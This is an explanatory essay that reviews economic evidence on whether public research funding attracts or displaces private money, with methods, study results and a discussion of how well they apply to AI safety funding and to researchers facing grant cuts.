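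### When governments respond to private money

Private money can also change how much governments spend. A finance ministry looking for savings may see how much foundations plan to spend on AI safety and decide that the government's own institute needs less money. Heutel looked for this effect in the tax returns of American nonprofits and found no evidence that private donations changed government grants.

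If governments gave less wherever foundations gave more, public and private money would move in opposite directions even though no donor had reacted to the state. Anyone interpreting the data has to consider this possibility.

### The basic regression

Economists who study research funding often use American universities, because the National Science Foundation surveys them every year on how much they spend on research and who pays. Blume-Kohout and colleagues used the survey to follow the life sciences at 272 universities from 1998 to 2006. One of their simpler models is a regression, a formula that a computer fits to the data as closely as possible:

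N(u,t) = α + β × F(u,t−1) + μ(u) + τ(t) + ε(u,t)

N(u,t) is the money that university u received from everyone except the federal government in year t. F(u,t−1) is its federal money from the previous year, used because outside funders cannot react to grants they have not yet seen. The university effect μ(u) is a fixed amount for each university that accounts for its permanent features, such as its size. The year effect τ(t) accounts for whatever affects every university in the same year, such as a recession. α is a constant, and ε(u,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

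β is the change in funding from other sources for each extra federal dollar. At −1, other funders give a dollar less, as with the two donors who paid $4 million each in tax. At 0, they do not react, and the total grows by the size of the grant. The main estimate of Blume-Kohout and colleagues is 0.33, which means that other funders add 33 cents and the total rises by $1.33. Kealey's claim requires a value below −1. The British government's average of £2 of private research spending for each public pound would be a value of 2.

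Feldman, Graddy-Reed and Lanahan (2015), in *Crowding in the out Crowd*, read a value of 0 as a sign that public and private funders support different kinds of work. It could equally mean that attraction and displacement are both strong and cancel out. Gannaway, Heutel and Price, in *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, found both effects in the same data. National Science Foundation grants brought universities more donations but made the average donation smaller.

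The definition of N also affects the answer. Blume-Kohout and colleagues counted all non-federal money, including what a university spends from its own funds. A university that wins a federal grant often has to pay part of the project's costs, and it may not recover all its overheads. *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds, R&D field*, from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), lists $1.9 billion of such cost sharing and $7.1 billion of unrecovered overheads for 2024, together about a sixth of all non-federal money. Some of this spending rises automatically with federal grants, and the regression records it as money that the grants attracted. Counting only money from companies and foundations avoids this problem.

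### Separating cause from correlation

Strong universities attract every kind of money, which can make public grants seem to attract more outside money than they do. Suppose one university has $100 million of federal money and $50 million from other sources, while a smaller one has $10 million and $5 million. A comparison of the two would show 50 cents of other money for each extra federal dollar, even if no outside funder considered federal grants when deciding what to give.

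University effects control for permanent differences between universities by comparing each one with itself in other years. When Blume-Kohout and colleagues added these effects, the estimate fell from 0.47 to 0.31. But university effects don't account for a university that is improving. If it hires a famous cancer researcher, it will probably win more money from both the NIH and drug companies over the next few years, and the NIH money will appear to have attracted the drug company money. Andreoni gives the example of a natural disaster, after which governments and donors both give more to the Red Cross. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 similarly increased both public and private spending on AI safety, so a simple comparison of the two before and after the release would suggest that public money strongly attracts private money.

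One university's accounts can mislead for the same reason. The Trump administration froze $2.2 billion of Harvard's multi-year grants in 2025. *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (Blonigen, 2026) reported that the university's federal research revenue then fell by about $120 million, to $506 million. Its other outside research money fell by $12 million, or 10 cents for each federal dollar lost. There is no sign in these figures that private funders replaced the government money, but those funders may have been reacting to Harvard's political dispute or to the economy, and we can't observe what they would have given without the freeze.

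Economists need a source of changes in federal money that has nothing to do with the university itself, which they call an instrumental variable. The NIH consists of separate institutes for particular diseases and fields, and Congress sets a budget for each. Blume-Kohout and colleagues broke down each university's 1997 NIH grants by institute, then calculated what the university would have received in later years if its money from each institute had grown in line with that institute's budget.

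Suppose two equally good universities each receive $10 million from the NIH. The first gets $8 million from the cancer institute and $2 million from the allergy institute, and the second gets the reverse. Congress then doubles the cancer budget and leaves the allergy budget alone. If each university keeps its share of each institute's budget, the first should receive $18 million and the second $12 million, a $6 million gap that isn't caused by better hiring. If actual grants match this prediction, and money from other funders rises by $3 million at the first university and $1 million at the second, then the extra $6 million in federal money has attracted $2 million from other funders, or about $0.33 per federal dollar.

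The method works only if the predictions track actual funding, which they did closely, and if the institutes' budgets affect outside funders only through the grants. Nobody can test the second condition directly. If Congress increased the cancer budget just as drug companies became more interested in cancer, the estimate would again be too high. Blume-Kohout and colleagues therefore checked whether more drugs entered clinical trials for a disease when the relevant institute's budget grew, and found no significant relationship. This somewhat reduces the concern about companies, but the check does not cover foundations.

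Comparing winners and losers of the same competition is closer to a real experiment. Andreoni and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 applications to a British lottery fund for charities. A panel scored every application, but sometimes a charity with a slightly lower score won the grant, so the researchers could compare how the incomes of similar winners and losers changed afterwards. The Alignment Project could support a similar study if it published the scores of rejected proposals.

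Dynamic panel models use past funding figures instead of an outside event. A department with a company contract this year will probably have one next year, so economists add last year's company money to the regression. They study yearly changes, but last year's figure includes that year's good or bad luck, which also affects the change from that year to this one. They therefore predict recent changes from older figures. To explain why a department's company money rose in 2014, for example, they use its company money in 2012 and earlier, which luck in 2013 or 2014 cannot have affected.

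Past funding is a less credible instrument than an act of Congress because a department's steady improvement over ten years can raise both its past and its current funding. Lanahan and colleagues used past funding as an instrument in a study of 3,460 university fields from 2010 to 2014. Their instruments failed a standard validity test, which they attribute partly to the large number of instruments, and they do not claim that their results show cause and effect.

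Earlier studies of companies had similar problems. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), a review by David, Hall and Toole, covered 35 years of research and found mixed results. It also criticised the literature for not adequately specifying what experiment the researchers had in mind.

### From elasticities to dollars

Some studies report an elasticity, the percentage change in private money when public money rises by one per cent. It is not the same as β, and a large elasticity can go with a small number of dollars. The conversion is:

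private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private money ÷ public money)

Lanahan and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.468 for company money. This is larger than 0.33, but each extra federal dollar goes with less than 5 cents from companies, because companies pay for little university research. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* puts federal money at $64.6 billion in 2024 and business money at $6.4 billion. One per cent more federal money would be $646 million, and 0.468 per cent more business money would be about $30 million.

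The ratio of private to public money also makes it risky to apply an elasticity from one field to another. In AI safety, philanthropic money is roughly five times public money, so Lanahan and colleagues' elasticity for nonprofit funders, 0.411, would imply that each public dollar attracts about $2 from foundations. That figure is large almost entirely because the calculation multiplies the elasticity by five. A foundation that already funds most of a field has little reason to react to a small public budget as strongly as a minor funder reacts to the NIH.

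Departments with no private money are also a problem, because economists usually estimate elasticities from logarithms and zero has no logarithm. Company money was zero in a third of Lanahan and colleagues' observations, and they replaced those zeros with ones. Blume-Kohout and colleagues considered a similar fix, but found that their results depended strongly on whether they replaced each zero with $1 or $1,000, and chose to use dollar amounts instead of logarithms. With a replacement of $1, a department that wins its first company contract, worth $10,000, appears to have increased its company money ten-thousandfold, so a few small contracts can strongly influence the estimate.

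## What the estimates show, and whether they apply to AI safety

Most economic studies of how private funders react to public research money cover American companies, universities and charities. At research universities, an extra federal dollar tends to come with between a few cents and about 65 cents more from other sources, depending on what the study counts. Companies and ordinary charities cut back more often. None of these studies includes AI safety, and the field's finances are so unlike a university's that the figures are a poor guide to it.

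### Companies that take public research money

David, Hall and Toole tabulated 33 earlier results in their review, *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* Most came from companies that did research under government contracts. In 11 results, public money displaced private money on balance. Of the other 22, some showed public money attracting private money, and several showed no clear effect in either direction.

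Displacement appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of individual companies or smaller units, such as laboratories, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of industries or whole countries. David, Hall and Toole suggest why. Some industries have better scientific opportunities than others, so governments and companies both spend more there, which can make it look as if public money attracts company spending. Public money also raises researchers' pay, which increases total company spending even if nobody does more research. Comparing two companies in the same year doesn't show this increase because it affects both. But some of the difference may be real, since a discovery that one company makes with public money can lead others to invest, and only a study of the whole industry would detect that. David, Hall and Toole don't settle which explanation matters most.

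Studies of individual companies have a different weakness because officials choose who gets the contracts. The economist Frank Lichtenberg followed 167 companies for six years. More public money went with more company spending when he compared each company with itself over time, but with less company spending when he used an instrumental variable.

National totals avoid the problem of who gets the contracts but leave very few observations. Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding "Crowd In" Private Funding of Science?*, used annual US totals from 1953 to 1995, at most 43 data points. In an estimate he called preliminary, he found no sign that past government funding had displaced private funding, and he concluded that private funders could not be expected to make up for federal cuts. Later economists cite him for different numbers. Lanahan and colleagues report 62 cents of extra industry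 money per federal dollar of basic research, and Blume-Kohout and colleagues report 8 cents of academic spending. These may be different outcomes from the same paper. Neither figure accounts for economic growth or shifts in federal budgets, either of which could raise public and private research spending together.

Companies may also take years to react. Toole, one of the three reviewers, studied American drug companies over 15 years, comparing their spending in seven areas of medicine with public research in the same areas. A 1 per cent increase in accumulated public basic research raised company spending by about half a per cent, but only after six to eight years. Most of the other studies compare public and private money from the same year, so they would miss an effect this slow.

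### University research

For universities, the most convincing estimate is 33 cents, which Blume-Kohout and colleagues obtained by using the budgets of the NIH's institutes as an instrumental variable. Its margin of error runs from about 18 to 48 cents. Lanahan and colleagues report that the 2015 journal version put the effect at 26 cents.

The response from other funders varied widely between universities. Among the third of universities with the least federal life-science money in 1998, other funders added 91 cents per federal dollar. Among the third with the most, they added 21 cents, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. The 40 universities that appeared in a well-known national top 50 attracted 19 cents, and the rest 46 cents. Blume-Kohout and colleagues also tried the same method with percentages instead of dollars, which meant dropping 93 universities that had no money from some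 sources in some years. Among the remaining 179, which were mostly larger, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 33-cent estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on universities where federal money was scarce.

Lanahan and colleagues studied which outside funders respond to federal funding. They included only fields, roughly equivalent to departments, that had federal money in every year from 2010 to 2014. These made up 35 per cent of all fields but received about 91 per cent of the federal money. They estimated elasticities of 0.468 for companies, 0.411 for nonprofits and 0.217 for state and local governments.

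In dollars, these responses are small. The federal government paid for 63 per cent of the research, and companies, nonprofits and states for only 5 to 6 per cent each. Each extra federal dollar therefore came with about 4 cents from companies, 4 cents from nonprofits and 2 cents from states. In Lanahan and colleagues' example, an average life-science field at a public university that received an extra $224,000 of federal money would also receive about $8,900 more from companies and $12,800 more from nonprofits.

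Part of the gap between 10 cents and 33 cents probably comes from what the studies counted. Lanahan and colleagues left out universities' own money, which Blume-Kohout and colleagues included. That money is the largest source of university research funding after the federal government. Agarwal, writing for the Association of American Universities, puts it at $30.2 billion in fiscal 2024.

Computer science is the closest of the fields studied to AI safety. In mathematics and computer science departments as a whole, Lanahan and colleagues found no effect of federal money on any funder that held up across their methods. But in the quarter of departments with the largest research budgets, they found the biggest elasticities in the paper, 1.212 for companies and 1.060 for nonprofits. The difference could be real, since companies may follow federal money mainly to the best-known departments. However,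 the researchers tested some 90 combinations of field, funder and type of university, so a few extreme values will turn up by chance. Companies also became seriously interested in machine learning in the years 2010 to 2014, which could have raised federal and company money together.

Even the large elasticities imply little extra money. The federal government paid for 74 per cent of university research in mathematics and computer science, and universities themselves paid for 16 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other funders. If those other funders had an elasticity of 1.2, an extra federal dollar would bring in about 16 cents from them.

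### Gifts from donors

Studies of donations find larger effects in both directions. Abigail Payne, whose work Blume-Kohout and colleagues set out to extend, used instrumental variables and data from after 1980 and found that an extra federal research dollar raised private donations to research universities by 64 to 68 cents. At institutions that did little research, each extra dollar reduced donations, by 9 cents at universities that granted no degree above a master's and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges.

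This fits poorly with the idea that a federal grant signals quality to donors who know little about the recipient. Blume-Kohout and colleagues found the opposite pattern: other research money rose by about a dollar at universities that grant no doctorates. The two studies could both be right, because theirs measured research spending and the other measured gifts for any purpose. If so, the smaller institutions gained research money from other sources while losing gifts.

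Gannaway and colleagues had much finer data, a record of every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) brought more gifts but a smaller average gift. For example, if 1,000 people give $100 each, and a grant raises the number of gifts to 1,100 but lowers the average to $91, the total hardly changes. They found no such effects from other federal research money. Donors' reactions to expert review don't easily explain this difference, because the National Institutes of Health reviews proposals as thoroughly as the NSF does. Previous and in-state donors also reacted differently from new and distant ones.

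Displacement is larger among charities outside research. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, estimate that government grants to charities reduce other giving by about 72 per cent of the grants' value, mostly because the charities do less fundraising. Meer and Tajali (2021), in *Charitable Giving Responses to Education Budgets*, studied gifts to American schoolteachers through the website DonorsChoose. Gifts rose with school budgets in the raw data, but when Meer and Tajali used an instrumental variable, they found that larger budgets slightly reduced giving.

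A government can also attract gifts by making its own money conditional on them. Texas matches private gifts for research at eight of its public universities. According to Inside Higher Ed, researchers at Southern Methodist University found that universities in the programme received 37.2 per cent more in private gifts each year than comparable institutions, or about $6.7 million. Some of those donors may have brought forward gifts they had already planned, or relabelled them to qualify. The same uncertainty applies to the private donor Jaan Tallinn's offer of $10 million to Lightcone Commons on condition that others matched it.

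### When private money comes first

Private giving may also reduce public support, a possibility that Becker and Lindsay (1994) raised in *Does the Government Free Ride?* Most of the evidence comes from American public colleges, where state legislatures set the budgets. Using data on more than 1,000 of these colleges, Sav (2012) estimated in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* that each dollar of private gifts reduced state funding by 83 cents. The estimated reduction was 71 cents at research universities that grant doctorates and $1.10 at two-year colleges.

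These estimates vary widely. Sav compares his 83 cents with earlier estimates of 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s. A companion study, *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education*, used an instrumental variable and got 43 cents. Legislatures may have changed their behaviour between decades, but the differences may equally come from the choice of method.

Research agencies also probably behave differently from state legislatures. A legislature sets a single sum for a college's teaching and research, and can take the college's gifts into account. An agency such as the NIH chooses between proposals, and has less reason to mark one down because the applicant's university has generous alumni. This is consistent with Heutel, who did not find any such effect among American nonprofits.

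The effect could run the other way if officials take private money as a sign of quality. *Financial Disclosure by Contractors and Government Funding Allocation* (Chi, 2026) studies accounting rules that made American public universities disclose more about their finances. After the rules took effect, federal grants to public research universities fell relative to those at private ones, and federal money followed earlier private funding more closely. Chi thinks the disclosures helped agencies monitor universities better and gave them information that only insiders had before. This is evidence about how agencies divide a budget between universities. None of these studies examines how a government sets the budget for a field that donors already fund, which is the question that matters for AI safety.

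### Why the estimates differ

In the table, a plus sign means other funders add money for each extra dollar, and a minus sign means they withdraw money.

| Study | Whose money responds | Data and method | Response to one extra dollar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David, Hall and Toole | Companies | Review of 33 results | Displacement in 9 of 19 narrow and 2 of 14 broad studies | Officials choose the companies; industry trends distort broad studies |
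| Diamond | Industry; universities | US totals, 1953–1995 | +62 cents; +8 cents, as later papers report | No allowance for common causes |
| Payne | University donors | Instrumental variables, after 1980 | About +65 cents at research universities; −45 cents at liberal arts colleges | Gifts need not be for research |
| Blume-Kohout and colleagues | All non-federal funders | 272 universities, 1998–2006; NIH budgets as instrument | +33 cents | Includes universities' own money |
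| Lanahan and colleagues | Companies; nonprofits; states | 3,460 university fields, 2010–2014; past funding as instrument | About +4, +4 and +2 cents | Instruments failed a validity test |
| Gannaway and colleagues | Individual donors | Every gift to one university, 1938–2012 | More gifts, smaller average | One university |
| Andreoni and Payne | Donors to charities | More than 8,000 charities | −72 cents | Charities in general |
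| Meer and Tajali | Donors to schoolteachers | Online gifts; instrumental variable | Slightly negative | Schools |
| Sav | State governments, after private gifts | More than 1,000 public colleges | −83 cents | Includes money for teaching |
| *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* | State governments, after private gifts | Public colleges; instrumental variable | −43 cents | Includes money for teaching |
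| Heutel | Donors; governments | Nonprofits' tax returns | Donors add money; governments do not react | Charities in general |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. For Lichtenberg's companies and for Meer and Tajali's schools, using an instrumental variable changed the estimate from positive to negative, indicating displacement. It only moved Blume-Kohout and colleagues' estimate from 29 to 33 cents. A positive correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of attraction, and Diamond's results and some of the industry studies in the review offer little more evidence than that.

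The effect probably also depends on who receives the grant. A charity that relies on appeals can stop sending them when a government grant arrives. A university has a permanent fundraising office, and its scientists compete for grants one project at a time, so a federal grant to one laboratory need not stop another from applying elsewhere. AI safety nonprofits are somewhere in between. Many have a few staff and hold one fundraising drive a year, which makes them look more like charities, but their funders judge them on research, as university funders do.

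The estimates of how private funders respond don't support Kealey's strongest claim, that public money displaces more private money than it provides. The largest average displacement among them, which Andreoni and Payne found for charities, is 72 cents per public dollar, leaving a net gain of 28 cents. There is better evidence for his weaker claim, that public money displaces a good deal of private money, though more of that evidence comes from companies and charities than from research universities.

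### Why the figures do not carry over to AI safety

The university studies cover a system where the government pays for most of the research and foundations pay for a little. Van Doren, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts 2023 funding at about $60 billion from the federal government and $6.7 billion from nonprofits, or 11 cents of nonprofit money for each federal dollar. AI safety received about $5 of philanthropic money for each public dollar in 2025.

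Suppose governments spend an extra $10 million on a field. Lanahan and colleagues' elasticity of 0.411 for nonprofits implies that foundations add about $460,000 at the university ratio and about $21 million at the 2025 AI safety ratio. If philanthropic spending reaches the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026 and public spending is still around $100 million, the implied addition is $76 million.

Applying the dollar ratio instead of the elasticity gives a very different answer. If other funders add 33 cents per public dollar, as Blume-Kohout and colleagues found, the extra $10 million brings in $3.3 million, which in AI safety would mean an elasticity of about 0.07. There is no statistical reason to prefer either assumption, because no university in these studies had finances similar to those of AI safety. An advocate of public funding could quote $76 million and an opponent $460,000 from the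 same coefficient.

The ratio also limits how much displacement the university data could show. If every American foundation stopped funding university research, universities would lose $6.7 billion, or 11 cents for each federal dollar. Foundations could not replace the government either. Van Doren calculates that they would need another $1.2 trillion of assets to do so at a spending rate of 5 per cent a year, and that all grantmaking foundations together have about $960 billion. In AI safety, both full displacement and full replacement are possible. At the same 5 per cent, a $2 billion endowment could cover the roughly $100 million a year that governments spend, and Coefficient Giving plans to spend ten times that sum in 2026. So the lack of large displacement at universities doesn't show that displacement would be small in AI safety, where donors could withdraw far more relative to government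 spending.

The signal that may attract donors at universities is also weaker in AI safety. The large AI safety foundations employ specialist staff and had funded the field for years before most governments started, so officials may learn more from Coefficient Giving's choice of grantees than it learns from theirs. Chi's finding that federal money can follow private money may be the more useful precedent. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project shows that private money can still follow public reviewers, though it is one grant from one company.

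The concentration of AI safety funding is another problem with applying these estimates. A regression on 272 universities averages over thousands of decisions by funders who mostly do not know one another. In AI safety, more than half of the philanthropic money in 2026 comes from one funder, and some of the others get money from the same household. There is no stable average response to estimate, because the effect of public funding depends on the rules that a few people follow. The same rule can lead public funding to attract philanthropic money at one time and displace it at another.

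For example, a nonprofit might need $10 million a year. Its main foundation will match what everyone else gives, because the nonprofit does not want to depend on it for more than half of its income. Other donors give $3 million, so the foundation gives $3 million and the nonprofit is $4 million short. A government grant of $2 million then raises the other income to $5 million, and the foundation fills the budget by giving $5 million, so each public dollar has attracted another dollar. If the government gives another $2 million, the nonprofit needs only $3 million from the foundation, which cuts its gift by $2 million, a dollar for each new public dollar. A study of the whole $4 million would find no change in the foundation's giving, because the increase and the cut cancel out.

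If the foundation gives the $2 million it saves to another safety group, the field loses nothing, even though a study of the first nonprofit would show full displacement. The field does lose the money if the foundation spends it on malaria nets instead. Most foundations in AI safety also fund other causes, and outsiders cannot tell how firmly they have reserved the money for AI.

Even if public funding attracts private money, it might produce little extra research if the supply of trained people grows slowly. Suppose the field spends $600 million a year and governments add $60 million. If donors add 33 cents per extra public dollar, total spending rises by about $80 million, or 13 per cent. If competition for staff then raises the cost of each researcher by 10 per cent, the field gets only about 3 per cent more research. The life sciences at American universities may have less of this problem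 because they have many doctoral students.

The evidence on companies does not fully apply to the labs either. It mostly concerns governments that paid companies to do research, whereas governments in AI safety mostly pay their own institutes and outside academics. The more important question is whether a lab cuts its own safety work when a government institute tests its models for free. The lab might need fewer testers of its own, or it might hire more people to fix the problems the institute finds. David, Hall and Toole's review has no comparable case, and since no lab's safety spending is public, outsiders could not see the effect.

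Timing makes all of this harder to observe. The drug companies in Toole's study took six to eight years to respond to public research. Britain's institute was founded only in late 2023, and total philanthropic funding is forecast to more than triple from 2025 to 2026. Any slow response to public money will be hard to separate from that growth, which is probably due mostly to the wealth of AI investors and alarm about AI.

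### What a direct estimate would need

Economists could run the university regression on AI safety organisations if they had a record of each one's income by source and year. Trace already has much of the data on private funding, though with large gaps for some funders. The data on public funding is scattered across budget papers and agency websites. Even complete data would not by itself let economists separate cause from correlation.

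A competition with published scores would do better. The economists could follow the proposals that narrowly won and narrowly lost for three or four years, and record each team's income from every source, its staff and their salaries. The staff and salary records would show whether the money paid for more research or only for higher salaries. But Andreoni's study of British lottery grants had more than 5,000 applications, while the Alignment Project has about £27 million to give, in grants of up to £1 million. One round would be too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so several agencies would have to pool their records.

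Philanthropic funding is too concentrated for a regression to work, but that concentration makes a simpler method possible. Five funders account for almost nine-tenths of the philanthropic money forecast for 2026: Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation. If each recorded what it intended to give an organisation before a government announced its awards, and later published what it gave and where any savings went, outsiders could see most of the reaction directly. The funders would need to lodge those plans with someone independent beforehand, because a foundation that has just withdrawn from a group has an obvious reason to say it had already planned to leave.

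## What researchers do when public money is short

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, cut its funding for computer science at American universities from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. A professor who lost a grant that year could look for a company sponsor, apply to another agency, change subject or leave the university. Company sponsorship or a company job can make a researcher dependent on the company, so it matters how many researchers end up with either. Economists have tracked researchers through similar cuts, mostly in medicine.

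### After a federal programme shrinks

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) used the grant records of 22 American research universities from 2001 to 2017. The records list everyone paid by a research grant, from professors to undergraduates. The economists linked these people to patents, papers in the medical database PubMed and confidential tax records that identify their employers, so they could see who paid a researcher in a given year and what the researcher did afterwards.

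A researcher may lose funding because the work is going badly or because ideas in the subject have run out, and either would also reduce later output. To avoid this problem, Babina and colleagues studied cuts to whole federal programmes, each of which covers a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. They found 61 programmes whose budgets fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. Such drops often happen because an agency moves money to another programme for a year. The economists compared about 1,300 people who received most of their grant money from these programmes with about 16,700 who relied on programmes that never had such a drop.

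Before the cuts, the two groups' funding and output had moved in parallel. Patenting and start-ups in the related industries did not change afterwards, so the fields had probably not become less promising. The programmes' budgets recovered in less than three years, but the affected researchers' federal funding stayed lower.

| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
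| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding | +15%, not statistically significant |
| Private funding, in fields that usually get some | +29%, barely significant |
| Papers published | −15% |
| Papers on basic science | −26% |
| Papers that patents later cite | +29% |
| Yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent | From about 0.23% to 0.49% |
| Yearly chance of working at a new high-tech company | From about 0.23% to 0.05% |
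| Chance of working at a university | Down by about 30% from an average of 50% |

Babina and colleagues think researchers patented more mainly because company money replaced some of the federal money. A fall in productivity alone would have reduced patenting. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while company contracts often give the sponsor rights to the results. More than 40 per cent of the patents that went to private firms went to the firm that had paid for the research, compared with 1.6 per cent if the matches had been random. Most of the additional patents received few citations from later inventors.

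The cuts did the most harm to researchers who would soon need a new grant. Researchers whose federal awards were at least two years old lost about twice as much federal funding as those with newer awards, and the group with older awards accounted for nearly all the extra patenting. One-year grants are common in AI safety, and researchers on them always need a new grant soon.

The fall in papers is the least certain result. It is no longer statistically significant when the economists allow for a cut affecting everyone in a programme in similar ways, although the falls in basic and highly cited papers remain significant. PubMed covers only biomedical papers, so the study doesn't cover computer science publications.

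An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money* (2020), used a different design and reached similar conclusions. It measured how the federal share of a researcher's funding affected patents and later careers, using data on more than 235,000 people. According to NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?*, a summary of that version, a 10 per cent rise in the federal share reduced the chance of receiving a patent by 0.4 percentage points, about half the average rate, and raised the chance that a student or postdoc would later work for a high-tech start-up. Of the privately funded people who later took jobs at companies that sponsor university research, a fifth joined the company that had sponsored their own research.

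### How much private money fills the gap

Babina and colleagues found that private funding rose after federal cuts, while the university studies found that federal and private money usually rise together. These findings can both be true because Babina and colleagues followed individuals, and the university studies counted the money of whole departments or universities. If a company starts to sponsor a professor who has lost a federal grant and stops sponsoring another who hasn't, the first professor's private funding rises while the university's total private funding stays the same.

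Sponsors also replaced little of the lost federal money. The average researcher in the study got about 80 per cent of their funding from the federal government and 13 per cent from private sources. A 28 per cent fall in federal money therefore cuts total funding by about 22 per cent, and a 15 per cent rise in private money restores about 2 per cent of the original total. Even a 29 per cent rise would restore less than 4 per cent. So most researchers who lost federal money worked with less, and the effect on independence came from the minority who found a sponsor.

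Applicants who narrowly miss a single grant seem to cope better. In a 2011 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used the NIH's funding cut-offs to compare similar successful and unsuccessful applicants for its standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They attribute this to researchers usually finding another grant when they miss one.

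Both results can be true. When one applicant misses a grant, other funders still have money, but when a whole programme shrinks, everyone who relied on it looks for replacements at the same time. AI safety has few funders, and several of them share a donor, so a researcher who loses one funder may be closer to the situation that Babina and colleagues studied.

Laboratories short of money usually cut junior staff first. *Science, Interrupted* examined laboratories whose NIH grants were due for renewal and whose money arrived late. Over the two years around the delay, they cut monthly spending by more than 20 per cent on average, and by more than 90 per cent at the lowest point. They saved mostly by paying staff less or employing fewer of them. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

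Lasting cuts can push people out of universities for good. The American Defense Department was one of the largest funders of university research from 1945 to 1970, but cut its spending by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that early-career scientists it was funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Universities trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Some who left patented more, but the economists think the cuts reduced innovation overall in the related technologies. In the most exposed defence technologies, patents that drew on science rose at first, then declined for a long time. An early rise in patenting, like the one Babina and colleagues found, may therefore not last.

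### Competing for fewer grants

Success rates can fall even when budgets do not. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* reports that the share of proposals the NSF funded fell from 27 per cent in 2002 to between 20 and 22 per cent in 2004–2008, while the number of proposals rose by 40 per cent from its 2001 level. The NSF was therefore probably making at least as many awards as before. Each scientist had good reason to submit more proposals, but together they spent more time writing and reviewing them without increasing the money available.

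Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modeled how much research is lost when scientists compete for funding. The funder wants to support the best projects but cannot see how good they are, so it ranks written proposals. Writing a strong proposal takes time away from research, though it is easier when the idea is good. Each researcher decides how much effort to put into a proposal based on the chance of winning.

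The model is simple enough to solve by hand if reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Suppose that projects are worth between 25 and 100 points of scientific progress, and that weak ideas are more common than strong ones. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, the share of projects worth more than v points is (16/9) × (1 − v/100)². If the funder supports a share p of applicants, the weakest project it funds is worth

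v* = 100 × (1 − 0.75 × √p)

Competition raises the standard of proposals until a researcher with a project worth v* would lose as much research by writing a proposal as she would gain from the grant. Researchers with worse projects don't apply. A researcher with a better project, worth v, writes an equally strong proposal more easily and loses v*²/v points of research.

v* is 50 points at a success rate of 45 per cent and 71 points at 15 per cent. The rows below follow from these formulas. The third column uses a success rate of 5.7 per cent, the rate in a 2026 AI safety round.

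| Average per funded project, in points | 45% funded | 15% funded | 5.7% funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | 66 | 81 | 88 |
| Research lost to proposal writing | 38 | 63 | 77 |
| Net gain | 28 | 18 | 11 |
| Net gain if a grant also brings the winner prestige worth 25 points | 9 | −4 | −12 |

When the success rate falls from 45 to 15 per cent, the funder supports better projects but gets less from each. The net gain per 100 researchers falls from about 1,270 points to about 270, so cutting the budget by two-thirds removes almost four-fifths of that gain. If a grant also helps researchers win promotion, they will put even more effort into getting one, and at low success rates science would be better off without the competition.

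The numbers are illustrative, since Gross and Bergstrom did not base their parameters on data. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste a little, because applicants have less reason to perfect a proposal when the last improvements hardly affect the odds. But the general result, that competitions become wasteful when few applicants can win, does not depend on the particular numbers. It also has some practical support. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. A survey of leading American universities found that faculty spent 19 per cent of their available research time preparing proposals.

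Gross and Bergstrom recommend choosing by lottery among the proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Researchers then compete only to qualify, so the effort they waste depends on how many qualify, not how many win. Funders could also reward completed research or look for promising people themselves, as the largest AI safety foundations already do, but this favours people the funder already knows.

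The model covers only the decision to apply, but a researcher who stops applying has to find money elsewhere. As the odds of winning a public grant fall, a company that offers a contract after two meetings becomes more attractive, even if the contract stays the same. Nobody has measured how many researchers accept sponsorship for this reason.

### What researchers will give up

Funders can change researchers' choices through the terms of a grant as well as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. One group worked for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change plans. The other had NIH grants, with short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance for failure at renewal.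 The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research.

The economists matched the two groups on past achievement, but the institute chooses its scientists carefully and may see promise that publication records do not show. If the result holds, it suggests that how secure the funding is matters more to a researcher's freedom than whether it is public. A safety researcher on a one-year government grant could be more cautious than one on a five-year foundation grant.

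Researchers seem reluctant to change subject for money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist to even a marginally different topic. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft's estimate that a small shift required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost.

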